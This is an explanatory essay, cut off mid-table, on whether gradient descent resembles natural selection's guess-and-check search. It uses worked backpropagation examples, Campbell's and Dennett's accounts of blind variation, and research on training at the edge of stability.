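# Is Gradient Descent Guess-and-Check Search, Like Natural Selection?

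## The question and the two processes compared

Developers use gradient descent to train almost all modern neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the calculation gives useful results. Natural selection changes a population of living things over generations because some members leave more descendants than others. Writers on artificial intelligence often compare the two. In both, a simple rule repeated a vast number of times produces something intricate and capable that nobody designed part by part.

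Whether gradient descent is like natural selection depends largely on what happens in a single step of training. A step might be a trial, in which the procedure changes the network more or less at random and keeps the change if the network then does better. Natural selection is the standard example of this. Or a step might be a calculation, in which the procedure works out from the network's current state which change would improve it, and makes that change. People disagree about which description fits training, partly because they are not always asking the same question.

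### Training a network

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a network passes data through layers of connected nodes, loosely modelled on the neurons of a brain, and that each weight sets the strength of one connection. The largest models have billions or trillions of weights. Most start at random values, and training then adjusts them.

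Training needs a measure of how badly the network is doing, and this measure is the loss. For a language model learning to predict text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave that word a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7; if it gave it one in twenty, the loss is about 3. Each parameter then has a slope, which says how the loss would change if that parameter alone moved a little. The gradient is the complete list of slopes. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step against the gradient, again and again:

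θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the parameters together, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

For example, suppose a model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, predicts *ax* + *b*, and its only data point has an *x* of 2 and a right answer of 7. With *a* and *b* both at 1, the model predicts 3, so the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. Calculus gives a slope of −16 for *a* and −8 for *b*, so raising either would lower the loss, and raising *a* would lower it twice as fast. With a learning rate of 0.05, *a* goes to 1.8 and *b* to 1.4. The prediction rises to 5 and the loss falls to 4. Gradient descent reaches these values without testing any others. Someone working by guesses might instead try 0.9 for *a* and 1.3 for *b*, find a loss of about 15.2, keep the change because the loss fell, and guess again, even though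 *a* had moved the wrong way.

In a real network, backpropagation computes the slopes by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers, which gives the whole gradient in one pass. Working out the loss over all the training data at every step would take too much computation, so developers draw a random batch of examples and use the gradient for that batch. The method is therefore called *stochastic* gradient descent. A step that helps on one batch may do slight harm on others. Chance affects which examples are in the batch, but once the batch is drawn, the update rule determines the step.

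Developers train large models in stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts this base model to particular uses. Some post-training continues the same kind of training on narrower data, such as a large set of radiological images. Some uses reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Reinforcement learning involves trial and error, since the model produces answers and something scores them. But the trials normally differ in the answer, not in the parameters, which are still updated using gradients.

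### The walk downhill, and where the picture fails

Textbooks often explain gradient descent with a walker on a mountainside in thick fog. The walker's position stands for the values of the parameters, and the height of the ground stands for the loss. The walker can't see the valley but can feel which way the ground slopes, so he steps downhill and checks the slope again. The analogy is right that the method is local, meaning that each step uses only the slope at the current position.

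The mountainside analogy leaves out how the walker learns the slope. The walker could prod the ground with a foot in several directions, which is a kind of trial, or read the slope off an instrument. The difference hardly matters in the two dimensions of a mountainside, but it matters a great deal when there are billions. A good part of the dispute about evolution and training concerns this difference.

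The picture of a walker going downhill also gives the wrong idea about how gradient descent gets stuck. The walker would stop in the first hollow, which corresponds to a local minimum with a high loss. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), such minima are thought to be rare in high dimensions, and the usual obstacle is a saddle point, where the ground is level but rises in some directions and falls in others, as at a mountain pass. A rough calculation suggests why. At a local minimum, the ground curves upwards in every direction. If each direction had an independent 50% chance of curving upwards, a level point in 20 dimensions would be a minimum about once in a million cases, and 20 is a tiny number of parameters. Real loss surfaces don't follow these simple odds, so the calculation offers only an intuition.

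*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, traces the idea to an analogy with spin glasses, disordered magnetic materials whose energy surfaces physicists had already studied. It also reports proofs that some simplified models, notably deep linear networks, have no poor local minima. For networks used in practice, the evidence is good but there is no general theorem. The good solutions also seem to be connected. A straight line between two trained networks can cross a ridge of high loss while a curved route between them stays low. This is partly due to symmetry, because swapping two hidden nodes along with all their connections doesn't change what the network computes. The review therefore describes the surface as a set of wide, connected valleys.

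A surface like this suits any method that works by small local improvements, including small random changes followed by selection. So we cannot infer how training finds its steps from the fact that it succeeds without getting trapped.

### Natural selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Charles Darwin's example of wolves, some of which have longer legs than others. The longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and are less likely to starve, so they leave more young, and the young tend to have long legs too. Over many generations, long legs spread. Darwin thought that many rounds of this process could turn a patch of light-sensitive tissue into an eye.

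The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, and most later accounts start from them. In his 1978 wording, individuals within a species differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differences in reproduction). New variation comes ultimately from mutations, which are changes in the genetic material.

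Suppose that one wolf in ten has long legs, that long-legged wolves leave three surviving young for every two that the others leave, and that young always inherit their parents' leg length. The long-legged share then rises from 10% to 14%, then 20%, then 27% over three generations. The make-up of the population has changed, though no wolf's legs have grown. Biologists track these changes with tools such as the Price equation.

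Philosophers have found exceptions to Lewontin's conditions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a population evolves even though its two variants leave equal numbers of offspring, because one breeds twice as fast. The same article distinguishes a narrow use of "natural selection", which refers only to the sorting, from a wide use, which covers the whole cycle of variation, sorting and inheritance. Comparisons with training generally need the wide use, because sorting alone does not produce new variants.

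| | Training by gradient descent | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The parameters of one network | The make-up of a population |
| Where a change comes from | Slopes calculated from data | Mutation, and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction |
| Where chance enters | The draw of examples for each batch | The mutations themselves, and the luck of who survives |
| What counts as better | A lower loss, which developers define | More descendants |

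### Who holds what

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat AI training as similar to natural selection in relevant ways. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that when developers demand a new ability from an AI, a simple optimizer, not an engineer, finds the solution by "trial and error" while adjusting the parameters. Their *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* groups the two processes as optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters", but qualifies the comparison by explaining that gradient descent calculates, for every parameter, how much better or worse the predictions would have been if that parameter had been slightly different.

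In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman compares gradient descent to human evolution, and human learning to what a trained model picks up from the text it is given. He sees backpropagation as a vastly more efficient way of calculating the same kind of update that natural selection makes. The forum essay *Optimisation* also groups gradient descent with selection. It lists training a network on Atari games alongside bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics, and contrasts both with processes guided by predictions, such as a hacker's search for a way into a secure system.

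A mathematical claim supports these views. Under certain assumptions, including a fixed measure of fitness and tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction, random mutation followed by selection moves on average along the gradient of fitness. Buckman relies on a version of this claim in a footnote. How much it proves depends on how closely real evolution and real training meet the assumptions.

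Critics reply that gradient descent lacks the features that would most clearly make it resemble natural selection. One reader of *Optimisation* objected that it has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no real competition. Other critics agree only that both processes make local improvements and involve some randomness.

Some writers prefer a different biological comparison. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) suggested that evolution corresponds to the choice of a network's architecture and learning rule, and gradient descent to a brain's learning within one lifetime. Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, replied that this account of evolution is basically correct, but noted that psychologists such as Steven Pinker give lifetime learning a smaller role. Another reply offered the bacterium *E. coli* as a comparison,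 since it tumbles into random headings and swims straight for longer when conditions are good. The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares the breeder's choice of which traits to favour to a developer's choice of loss.

### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: how each step is found, how fast learning goes, and what kind of solution results. The critic who objects that gradient descent has no pool of candidates is talking about how steps are found. Yudkowsky and Soares call both processes blind, which also sounds like a claim about how steps are found, but they distinguish the two sharply on speed. Their *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* says that gradient descent learns much more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection writes into genes in a thousand generations. *Optimisation*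 is mostly about results. It warns that selected things tend to cope badly with unfamiliar conditions and need not intend the outcomes they reliably bring about. Yudkowsky and Soares's best-known use of evolution, as a reason to expect AI systems with goals that nobody intended, is also about results.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. In the toy model above, the loss is zero whenever 2*a* + *b* equals 7. If *a* and *b* both start at 1, gradient descent with small enough steps always heads for *a* = 2.6 and *b* = 1.8. Guessing from the same start might end at 3 and 1, or at 2 and 3, and fit the one data point equally well. On a new point, where *x* is 10, those three solutions predict 27.8, 31 and 23. Two methods can therefore find their steps differently and score equally well, but whether they have learned the same thing is a separate question.

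The question of how each process finds its steps comes first because the answer affects how much a single example can teach. Both of these affect which of the many possible solutions training reaches.

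## What counts as guess-and-check search

A procedure is guess-and-check search if it does four things:

1. It produces candidates, meaning actual alternatives to what it has now.
2. It produces them blindly. Nothing available to the procedure when it makes a candidate indicates whether that candidate will do better than the others it could have made.
3. It scores each candidate.
4. It uses the scores to decide which candidates to keep.

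In the earlier two-parameter model, *a* and *b* both started at 1. The guesser who tried 0.9 and 1.3 and kept the change because the loss fell did all four things, whereas gradient descent went straight to 1.8 and 1.4. If the goal were reversed, so that a higher loss counted as better, the guesser could easily try 0.9 and 1.3 again but would now reject them. Gradient descent, with its sign reversed to match, would go to 0.2 and 0.6. Its step depends only on what would help, while the guesser chooses what to try without using that information.

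### Campbell and Dennett

Most of this definition comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1960 described creative thought as "blind variation and selective retention". He restated the argument in his last paper, published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997). Campbell argued that living things gained an enormous amount of knowledge about their surroundings between some virus-like ancestor and a modern physicist, and that they could not have deduced all of it from what they already knew. The real gains came from explorations "beyond the limits of foresight or prescience, and in this sense blind". The explorations that succeeded began as blindly as the ones that failed, and the environment determined which succeeded.

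Campbell named three requirements: a mechanism for introducing variation, a consistent selection process, and a mechanism for preserving and reproducing what is selected. The definition above separates scoring from keeping because a procedure can measure its performance without using that measurement to choose between alternatives.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the same pattern generate-and-test, and he expected it to underlie all intelligence. His reason, given in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (Dennett, 1975), was that psychology must not explain intelligence by assuming it, for instance by putting a clever little man at the controls of the nervous system. Darwin's theory avoids this mistake because mutation needs no intelligence to produce the variants that selection sorts.

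Dennett later arranged creatures in a "Tower of Generate and Test", which Godfrey-Smith describes and criticises in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018). At the bottom, Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures try out actions in their heads and discard the bad ones before doing anything risky. Godfrey-Smith thinks Dennett sometimes defines Popperian creatures too broadly, by including any animal that uses information from its surroundings to filter which actions it tries. He argues that the process remains one of variation and selection only if something in the animal assesses the consequences of the options. Likewise, in training, information that shapes a change in advance is not a test of that change.

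### What "blind" means

Blind variation need not be random. Someone who tries every combination on a lock from 000 to 999 follows a fixed order, yet each attempt is blind. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell never required randomness, and concedes that his own earlier work wrongly equated the two. Simonton now treats blindness as a matter of degree, rating how much a person already knows about an idea's usefulness from 0 to 1, with ideas nearer 0 being blinder. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he had four arrangements to consider and knew that one of them would work, so each rated about 0.25, compared with 0.001 for each combination on a three-digit lock.

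Blind variation also has causes. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, give the example of gravel on a road, which tends to end up at the edges. Tyres knock the stones about, but not towards the edges in particular. Stones in the middle keep getting hit until they reach the edge, where they stay. Crystals grow in a similar way. Heat and currents move the molecules in a solution regardless of where the crystal has room for them, and those that happen to arrive in the right position stick to its surface.

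A blind process can also produce some variants far more often than others, as long as their usefulness is not the reason they are common. A loaded die, for example, lands on six more often whether or not six is the winning number. Whether biological mutation meets this condition is an empirical question.

A process can use randomness without being blind. Stochastic gradient descent draws each batch at random, but that does not make the step that follows a guess.

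### Local, greedy and short-sighted

People sometimes call gradient descent blind when they mean something else, perhaps that it is local, greedy or without foresight. A local search moves only to states close to the last one. A greedy search takes whatever looks best immediately and will not accept a loss now for a larger gain later. A search without foresight does not work out where a series of steps will lead.

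Water running down a hillside has all these properties. It moves onto adjacent ground, follows the steepest way down, and collects in any hollow in its path. But it does not try other directions first. Gradient descent works in much the same way, except that its steps occasionally raise the loss.

Guess-and-check search can lack any of these properties. Trying lock combinations in a random order is not local. Simulated annealing, which sometimes keeps a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck, is not greedy. A chess program that examines thousands of continuations before it moves has a good deal of foresight, which it gets by generating moves and testing them.

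### Eight cases

| Case | Produces candidates | Blindly | Scores each | Keeps by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random change, kept only if it helps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bacterium in a sugar gradient | Yes, headings | Largely | Yes | Good headings last longer |
| Bisection | Yes | Only within the remaining range | Yes | Keeps half the range |
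| Step-size line search | Yes, step lengths | Length mostly, direction no | Yes | Yes |
| Language model proposing code edits | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient descent | No, one step only | No | No, only the current state | No |

Trying combinations on a lock, random search, and making random changes but keeping only those that help all fully meet the definition, but they differ in how much each trial achieves. A wrong combination rules out only itself, so a three-digit lock takes about 500 attempts on average. Random search draws candidates from the whole range and remembers the best so far. With the third method, each new guess starts from the last success, so gains accumulate.

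The bacterium *E. coli* changes direction by tumbling, which gives it a largely random new heading. As it swims, it compares the current sugar concentration with the concentration a moment ago, and if the concentration is rising, it delays the next tumble. The headings are the candidates, and the cell tries them one at a time and keeps the good ones longer. Because the cell climbs a gradient by guessing, movement along a gradient does not show that the direction was calculated.

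Bisection is the usual way to find a number between 1 and 1,000 when each wrong guess gets the answer "higher" or "lower". Guessing the middle of the remaining range finds the number in at most ten attempts. The guesser does not know which half of that range holds the number, but has ruled out everything outside the range. Simonton does not count the steps of iterative algorithms as independent blind variations, because each step improves directly on the error of the one before. This reason applies even better to gradient descent than to bisection, since gradient descent uses the size of the error as well as its direction.

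Line search combines calculation with guess-and-check. It calculates the direction from the gradient, then tries several step lengths. In the two-parameter model, learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 give losses of 4, 0 and 16, so line search keeps 0.1. The guess-and-check is over a single number, however many parameters the model has, because the gradient has already set the direction.

Plain gradient descent does not check whether a step lowered the loss. With a learning rate of 0.3, the same model overshoots and its loss rises from 16 to 64. Guess-and-check search would discard this step, but gradient descent keeps it, calculates new slopes, and takes another step that raises the loss to 256. In practice, developers notice such failures and try a different learning rate, which is guess-and-check, but it happens outside the individual training steps.

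### Informed guessing

The code edits that a language model proposes are informed by extensive training, but they are still guesses. Suppose a developer wants a program to run faster. A language model suggests several edits, an automatic scorer runs and times each edited version, and the fastest versions go into the prompt for the next round. The candidates in this search are programs, and the language model's parameters need not change.

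A model trained on a great deal of code suggests kinds of edits that have worked elsewhere, whereas most random changes to a program's characters would break it. If one suggestion in ten is an improvement, the search will need about ten attempts to find one, compared with about a million if only one random change in a million is an improvement. The model's training greatly reduces the number of attempts, but the search still has to time the edits because it can't calculate which will be fastest.

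Campbell considered a similar case, the Logic Theorist, an early program associated with Herbert Simon that proved theorems in logic. One of its rules was to keep any transformation that made a statement more similar to the one it was trying to prove. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post, quotes Campbell's view that such a rule applies an already discovered partial truth. The rule greatly reduces the number of possibilities, but it misses roundabout proofs in which the statement must first become less similar to the target. The post is part of a disagreement with Bruce Neilson, who takes Campbell to mean that a rule of thumb is itself blind if it might be wrong. The post instead interprets Campbell as saying that only the search within the narrowed space is blind. This fits Campbell's words better, since he goes on to say that new discoveries need "a blind generation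 of alternatives" beyond what the rule supplies.

Like these rules of thumb, a gradient is fallible, because it describes only the immediate surroundings and only one batch of data. But the Logic Theorist and the language model use their knowledge to narrow the options and then try candidates, whereas gradient descent uses the gradient to determine a single step and takes it.

### Selecting among steps that nobody tried

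*Optimisation* classed gradient descent as a selective process, not a predictive one. A reader objected that gradient descent has no candidates and no competition, whereas selection needs a varied population from which some members are removed. Oliver Sourbut replied that "with a squint" gradient descent and natural selection are the same. Both work locally, with little or no foresight, in a high-dimensional space. He suggested that gradient descent can be seen as selecting among all the possible local steps, which compete on the basis of their local slopes.

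There is sound mathematics behind this reply. For a small step *d*, the loss is approximately

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · d

and of all the steps of a given length, the one directly against the gradient makes the right-hand side smallest. In the two-parameter model, the step to 1.8 and 1.4 has a predicted fall in loss of 16. A step of the same length that changed only *a* would have a predicted fall of about 14.3, and one that changed only *b*, about 7.2. So the chosen step does beat the others, in the sense that it would win if anyone compared them.

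But gradient descent never produces or scores the losing steps, and if untried alternatives can count as candidates, then almost any calculation is a selection process. Someone who divides 91 by 7 would be selecting 13 from all numbers, judged by how close each comes to 91 when multiplied by 7. If "selection" covers both long division and the evolution of the eye, calling gradient descent selection doesn't explain how training finds its steps. The reply is right about locality and foresight, which affect what kind of solution training can reach. Sourbut himself says that important practical differences lie in how each process proposes and promotes changes, which is close to the objector's point.

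Real trials can also produce the same step. Raising *a* alone to 1.01 lowers the loss by about 0.16, and raising *b* alone to 1.01 lowers it by about 0.08. Dividing these changes by the 0.01 increase gives slopes of about −16 and −8, the values calculus gives. This procedure makes and scores two candidates, but it keeps neither and uses the scores only to work out a direction. The resulting update is practically identical to the calculated one, so we can tell whether a step came from trials only by looking at the procedure that produced it.

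Another reader defended the comparison on different grounds, noting that natural selection does not maintain variation and that gradient descent likewise has no step that proposes anything new. This defense works only if "natural selection" means just the sorting of variants. Even then, sorting requires several variants, and gradient descent has one set of parameters.

The essay's two categories may be part of the problem. A gradient is a prediction of how much the loss would change if the parameters moved. For the step to 1.8 and 1.4, the predicted fall was 16 and the actual fall was 12. Gradient descent therefore predicts the effect of the next small step, but not how the finished network will behave. *Optimisation* allows for mixtures of selection and prediction, and gradient descent seems to be one.

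In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski describes a selection process as one that constructs an option, gets feedback on how good it is and tries again, with only the final output mattering. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every decision counts. Demski places stochastic gradient descent firmly on the selection side, because developers don't mind millions of steps with poor results as long as the final network is good. He adds that a search that considers only small changes to its latest option is rather like a search with a controller inside it that guides what to evaluate next.

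Demski's distinction is about what is at stake in each attempt, not whether the attempt is guessed or calculated, so this does not support Sourbut as it might seem to. The bacterium guesses its headings but is a control process, since it has only one path and its survival depends on it. Gradient descent calculates its steps and is still a selection process in Demski's sense, though it fits his description imperfectly, because he also says that selection chooses between "explicitly given possibilities" and a gradient step has no such list. Demski says that he has no precise formal definition. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* uses a stricter definition, which requires a search to evaluate a number of candidates before returning the best, and a single step of gradient descent does not meet it.

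### Guessing further back

Campbell also made the more ambitious claim that every shortcut around blind search is the product of earlier blind search. On that view, gradient descent could still count as blind variation. Bickhard and Campbell argue for the claim by elimination. If a process regularly fits some requirement, the cause is luck, selection or prior guidance. Luck does not explain regular success, and prior guidance must itself have come from luck or selection. *The Principle of Blind Variation* applies the idea to everyday practical problems, which people tackle with expectations about what will work that they owe to past successes and failures.

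A method can be discovered by trial and error without itself being guess-and-check search. Mathematicians may have arrived at calculus, and engineers at backpropagation, through a great deal of trial and error, but the pocket calculator has the same sort of history and multiplies without guessing.

Campbell also held that every shortcut itself involves some blind variation, which is harder to reconcile with gradient descent. Training includes chance in the parameters' starting values and the draw of the batches, but the update rule does not produce alternatives and test them. A defender of Campbell could answer that a gradient step adds no new knowledge and only works out what the data and the current parameters already imply. This would preserve Campbell's principle, but the defender would have to accept that the step is a deduction.

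Godfrey-Smith argues from animal learning that such improvement doesn't always depend on trial and error. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food without trying out any actions. A simple circuit of neurons can do this. Suppose one neuron detects food and is strong enough to trigger a response, while another detects the bell and is too weak to trigger it. If the bell neuron's connection strengthens whenever the neuron is active during the response, the bell will eventually trigger the response on its own. Learning to press a lever for food is different, because the animal has to press it once, perhaps at random, before the reward can have any effect. Some specialists doubt that the two kinds of learning are so distinct in real animals. Even so, the circuit shows that a system can learn by adjusting the strengths of its connections without testing one adjustment against another.

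## How backpropagation calculates a change to every weight

Backpropagation calculates an adjustment for every weight in the network at once. Like that small circuit of neurons, it needs no trials. For a network with only two weights, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

### Two weights by hand

The network multiplies its input *x* by a first weight, *w1*, and multiplies the result by a second weight, *w2*:

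h = w1 × x

prediction = w2 × h

Suppose *x* is 2, *w1* is 0.5, *w2* is 0.8 and the right answer is 1. Then *h* is 1 and the prediction is 0.8, which is 0.2 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, it is 0.02.

To find the slopes, backpropagation uses the chain rule, which says that rates of change multiply along a chain. If the loss changes three times as fast as the prediction, and the prediction changes twice as fast as some weight, then the loss changes six times as fast as that weight. The calculation starts at the loss and works backwards:

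1. The slope of half a squared error is the error itself, so the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.
2. The prediction is *w2* × *h*, so it changes *h* times as fast as *w2*. The slope for *w2* is −0.2 × 1 = −0.2.
3. The prediction also changes *w2* times as fast as *h*. The slope for *h* is −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16.
4. Since *h* is *w1* × *x*, it changes *x* times as fast as *w1*. The slope for *w1* is −0.16 × 2 = −0.32.

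The slope for *h* contains all the information from the later part of the network required to calculate the slope for *w1*, although *h* is not a weight and isn't adjusted directly. In a deeper network, backpropagation would reuse that number to calculate the slope for every earlier weight.

With a learning rate of 0.1, *w1* rises to 0.532 and *w2* to 0.82. The prediction becomes about 0.87 and the loss falls to about 0.008. The loss falls by 0.012 rather than the 0.014 calculated from the slopes, because the slopes change as the weights move.

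Nudging each weight and measuring the change in the loss would give practically the same slopes, as it did for *a* and *b* earlier. But backpropagation gets the −0.32 without nudging any weight, by multiplying −0.16 by 2.

### The same procedure in a large network

A textbook, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), describes the procedure for a network with any number of layers. In the forward pass, the computer runs the layers in order and stores what each one produces. It then calculates the loss and the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output. In the backward pass, it goes through the layers from last to first. At each layer, it uses the stored values and the slope from the layer above to calculate the slopes for that layer's weights and the slope to pass to the layer below.

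In most networks, a single value feeds into several later calculations. Its slope is then a sum:

slope of v = sum over every u that uses v of (slope of u) × (how fast u changes with v)

A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, so the slope for each weight is the sum of the contributions from all positions.

### What a whole gradient costs

For each time the forward pass multiplies a weight by an input, the backward pass does two multiplications, one to calculate the weight's slope and one to pass a slope further back. The two passes together therefore take roughly three times as much computation as running the network once, whether it has a thousand weights or a trillion.

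Mathematicians call this the cheap gradient principle. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024), a review, traces it to Phil Wolfe, who observed that the ratio of the work needed to compute a gradient to the work needed to compute the function itself stays below a constant, however many parameters there are. Baur and Strassen proved a version of it in 1983. Accounts of their theorem give different constants because they count different operations. The textbook gives a factor of 5 for polynomials, counting additions as well as multiplications. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) gives a factor of 3, but counts only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant. In practice, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), the factor is often about 4 or 5.

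The ratio of gradient compute to forward-pass compute doesn't depend on the number of weights because the backward pass visits each operation of the forward pass once. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) shows that this ratio for a whole program can't exceed the highest ratio for any single operation in it. The bound also covers functions with kinks, which many networks contain.

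Reusing intermediate results saves a lot of computation. Gasnikov and colleagues illustrate this with a function that multiplies *n* numbers together. The slope for each number is the product of all the others. With 1,000 numbers, computing these products separately would take almost a million multiplications, while a forward and a backward pass together take about 3,000. Measuring the slopes by nudging each number in turn would take 1,001 evaluations of the function, and a network with a billion weights would need a billion and one runs.

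The main drawback is memory use. The backward pass needs the values from the forward pass, so the computer must either store them or calculate them again. Gasnikov and colleagues describe this as the bottleneck in training large networks. Developers often compromise by storing some values and recalculating the rest.

### Why a score is not enough

To calculate the slopes in the two-weight network, we needed to know *x*, *h* and *w2*, and how they were connected. Someone who knew only that weights of 0.5 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.02 could not tell whether to raise or lower either weight without trying other weights. Guess-and-check search always has to try other weights to find this out, whereas backpropagation calculates it from information about the network before changing any weight.

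Backpropagation also gives far more information for the computation it uses. Evaluating the loss once gives a single number, while backpropagation takes a few times as much computation and gives one number for every weight.

Backpropagation works only if the computer has a record of the operations that led from the weights to the loss. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that the backward pass has no operations to trace if a value comes from a physical measurement, or from someone else's simulation software whose workings are hidden. The number of young a wolf raises is such a measurement. In reinforcement learning, a person or a separate program often scores the model's answers. This breaks the chain of calculations between the answer and its score, so developers have to sample answers and see how they score.

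### Steps that make the loss worse

The calculation above used the error, −0.2, but not the loss, 0.02. Developers record the loss to see how training is going, but plain gradient descent would take the same steps if they didn't.

This is why gradient descent can overshoot and carry on, as it did with *a* and *b*. In the two-weight network, the first step at a learning rate of 3 moves the weights in the right direction but much too far, to 1.46 and 1.4. The prediction jumps to about 4.1, and the loss rises from 0.02 to about 4.8. The next step raises the loss to about 790,000.

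How far is too far depends on the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. In a simple bowl with curvature *S*, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*S*, where η is the learning rate. If *S* is greater than 2/η, each step lands on the opposite side of the bowl, higher up than before. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, gives an exact version for any smooth loss:

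change in loss = −(‖d‖² / 2η) × (2 − ηr)

Here ‖*d*‖ is the length of the step and *r* is a weighted average of the curvature along it. The loss falls only if *r* is less than 2/η. In the two-weight network, *r* was about 3.3 for the step with a learning rate of 0.1, well below the limit of 20. For the step with a learning rate of 3, *r* was about 8.1, well above the limit of 0.67.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that successful training usually reaches this limit. They trained networks on all the training data at every step, so the results didn't depend on a random choice of batches. The largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed close to that value. The loss then went up and down from one step to the next but continued to fall over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.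 A small enough learning rate avoids it, but training then takes longer (3,700 steps instead of 1,000 in one of their comparisons). A procedure that rejected every step that raised the loss would have rejected many of the steps in these successful runs.

For several years, it was unclear why such training didn't diverge. Building on earlier work by Damian, *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains that bouncing from side to side pushes the weights towards places where the curvature is lower.

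The two-weight network does this too. It fits its one data point perfectly whenever *w1* × *w2* is 0.5, so it has many solutions. The curvature at a solution is 4 × (*w1*² + *w2*²), which is lowest, at 4, when the two weights are equal. From the original starting point, very small steps lead to a solution with a curvature of 4.29. But with a learning rate of 0.48, any solution with a curvature above 4.17 is unstable, including this one. The loss over the first five steps goes from 0.020 to 0.015, 0.020, 0.014, 0.019 and 0.013. Every second step raises the loss, but every step shrinks the difference between the squares of the two weights. After ten steps, very small steps from that point would lead to a solution with a curvature of 4.17, and from then on the bounces die away.

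Cohen and colleagues average out the bounces in real networks and find that the loss always falls along the averaged path. Their derivation is informal, but it accurately predicted the paths of several kinds of network, though less so at high learning rates. Litman argues that training reaches the limit because the loss can only fall so far in total. Summing the formula above over many steps then implies that the curvature can't stay well below 2/η while the weights keep moving substantially. Researchers still don't fully understand why the curvature of neural networks tends to rise during training.

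Language models seem to behave similarly, although researchers disagree about how generally. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, found the edge of stability in most of the pretraining of models with up to 787 million parameters, but not when the learning rate or the batches were small enough. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, trained a model with 150 million parameters and concluded that most training happens at such an edge whatever the batch size, but that with smaller batches the noise from the batches sets the limit. They think Cai and colleagues missed this because they tested only changes in the learning rate, whereas Meterez and colleagues also changed the batch size. This seems plausible, but both groups used models far smaller than today's largest.

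At the edge of stability, the gradients that follow a bad step correct for it. This might look like the checking half of guess-and-check, but gradient descent doesn't reject the step.

### What people choose by trial

The starting point for gradient descent is partly a matter of chance. If both weights in the small network started at zero, both slopes would be zero and the weights would never change. Developers therefore start from random numbers. They normally draw and train only one set, so there is no competition between different starting points.

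They do choose the learning rate by trial and error. Meterez and colleagues trained their model at a range of learning rates for each batch size and used the best. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) show how much can depend on this choice. They trained small image-recognition networks from the same starting weights with ten versions of the update rule and learning rates from one ten-millionth upwards. At the lowest rates, the loss had barely fallen after 200,000 steps, while some runs at the highest rates diverged.

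Experience narrows the range of learning rates to try but doesn't usually show in advance which will work best, so choosing one is still guess-and-check search, whether a person or a program does it. Batch size, the number of layers and the version of the update rule are often chosen in a similar way. But this search covers a fairly small number of settings, while gradient descent calculates the changes to billions of weights within each run.

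The settings can still affect what a network learns, as well as how fast it learns. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell cars from trucks until it reached the edge of stability. They then continued training from the same weights twice, once with the original learning rate and once with half of it. The network made faster progress with the original rate on images that the researchers had distorted or deliberately mislabelled, and with the lower rate on typical images and those near the boundary between the two classes. The effect was weaker in tasks with more classes. So a developer who picks a learning rate by trial also influences, perhaps unknowingly, which examples the network learns first.

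### Why batch noise is not mutation

The random choice of batches looks more like mutation, since it affects the weights directly and happens at every step. To see what it does, add a second data point to the two-weight network, with an *x* of 1 and a right answer of 0.3. At the original weights, the prediction for this point is 0.4, which is too high, so the slopes have the opposite sign:

| Batch | Slope for w1 | Slope for w2 |
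|---|---|---|
| First point only | −0.32 | −0.2 |
| Second point only | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Both points | −0.12 | −0.075 |

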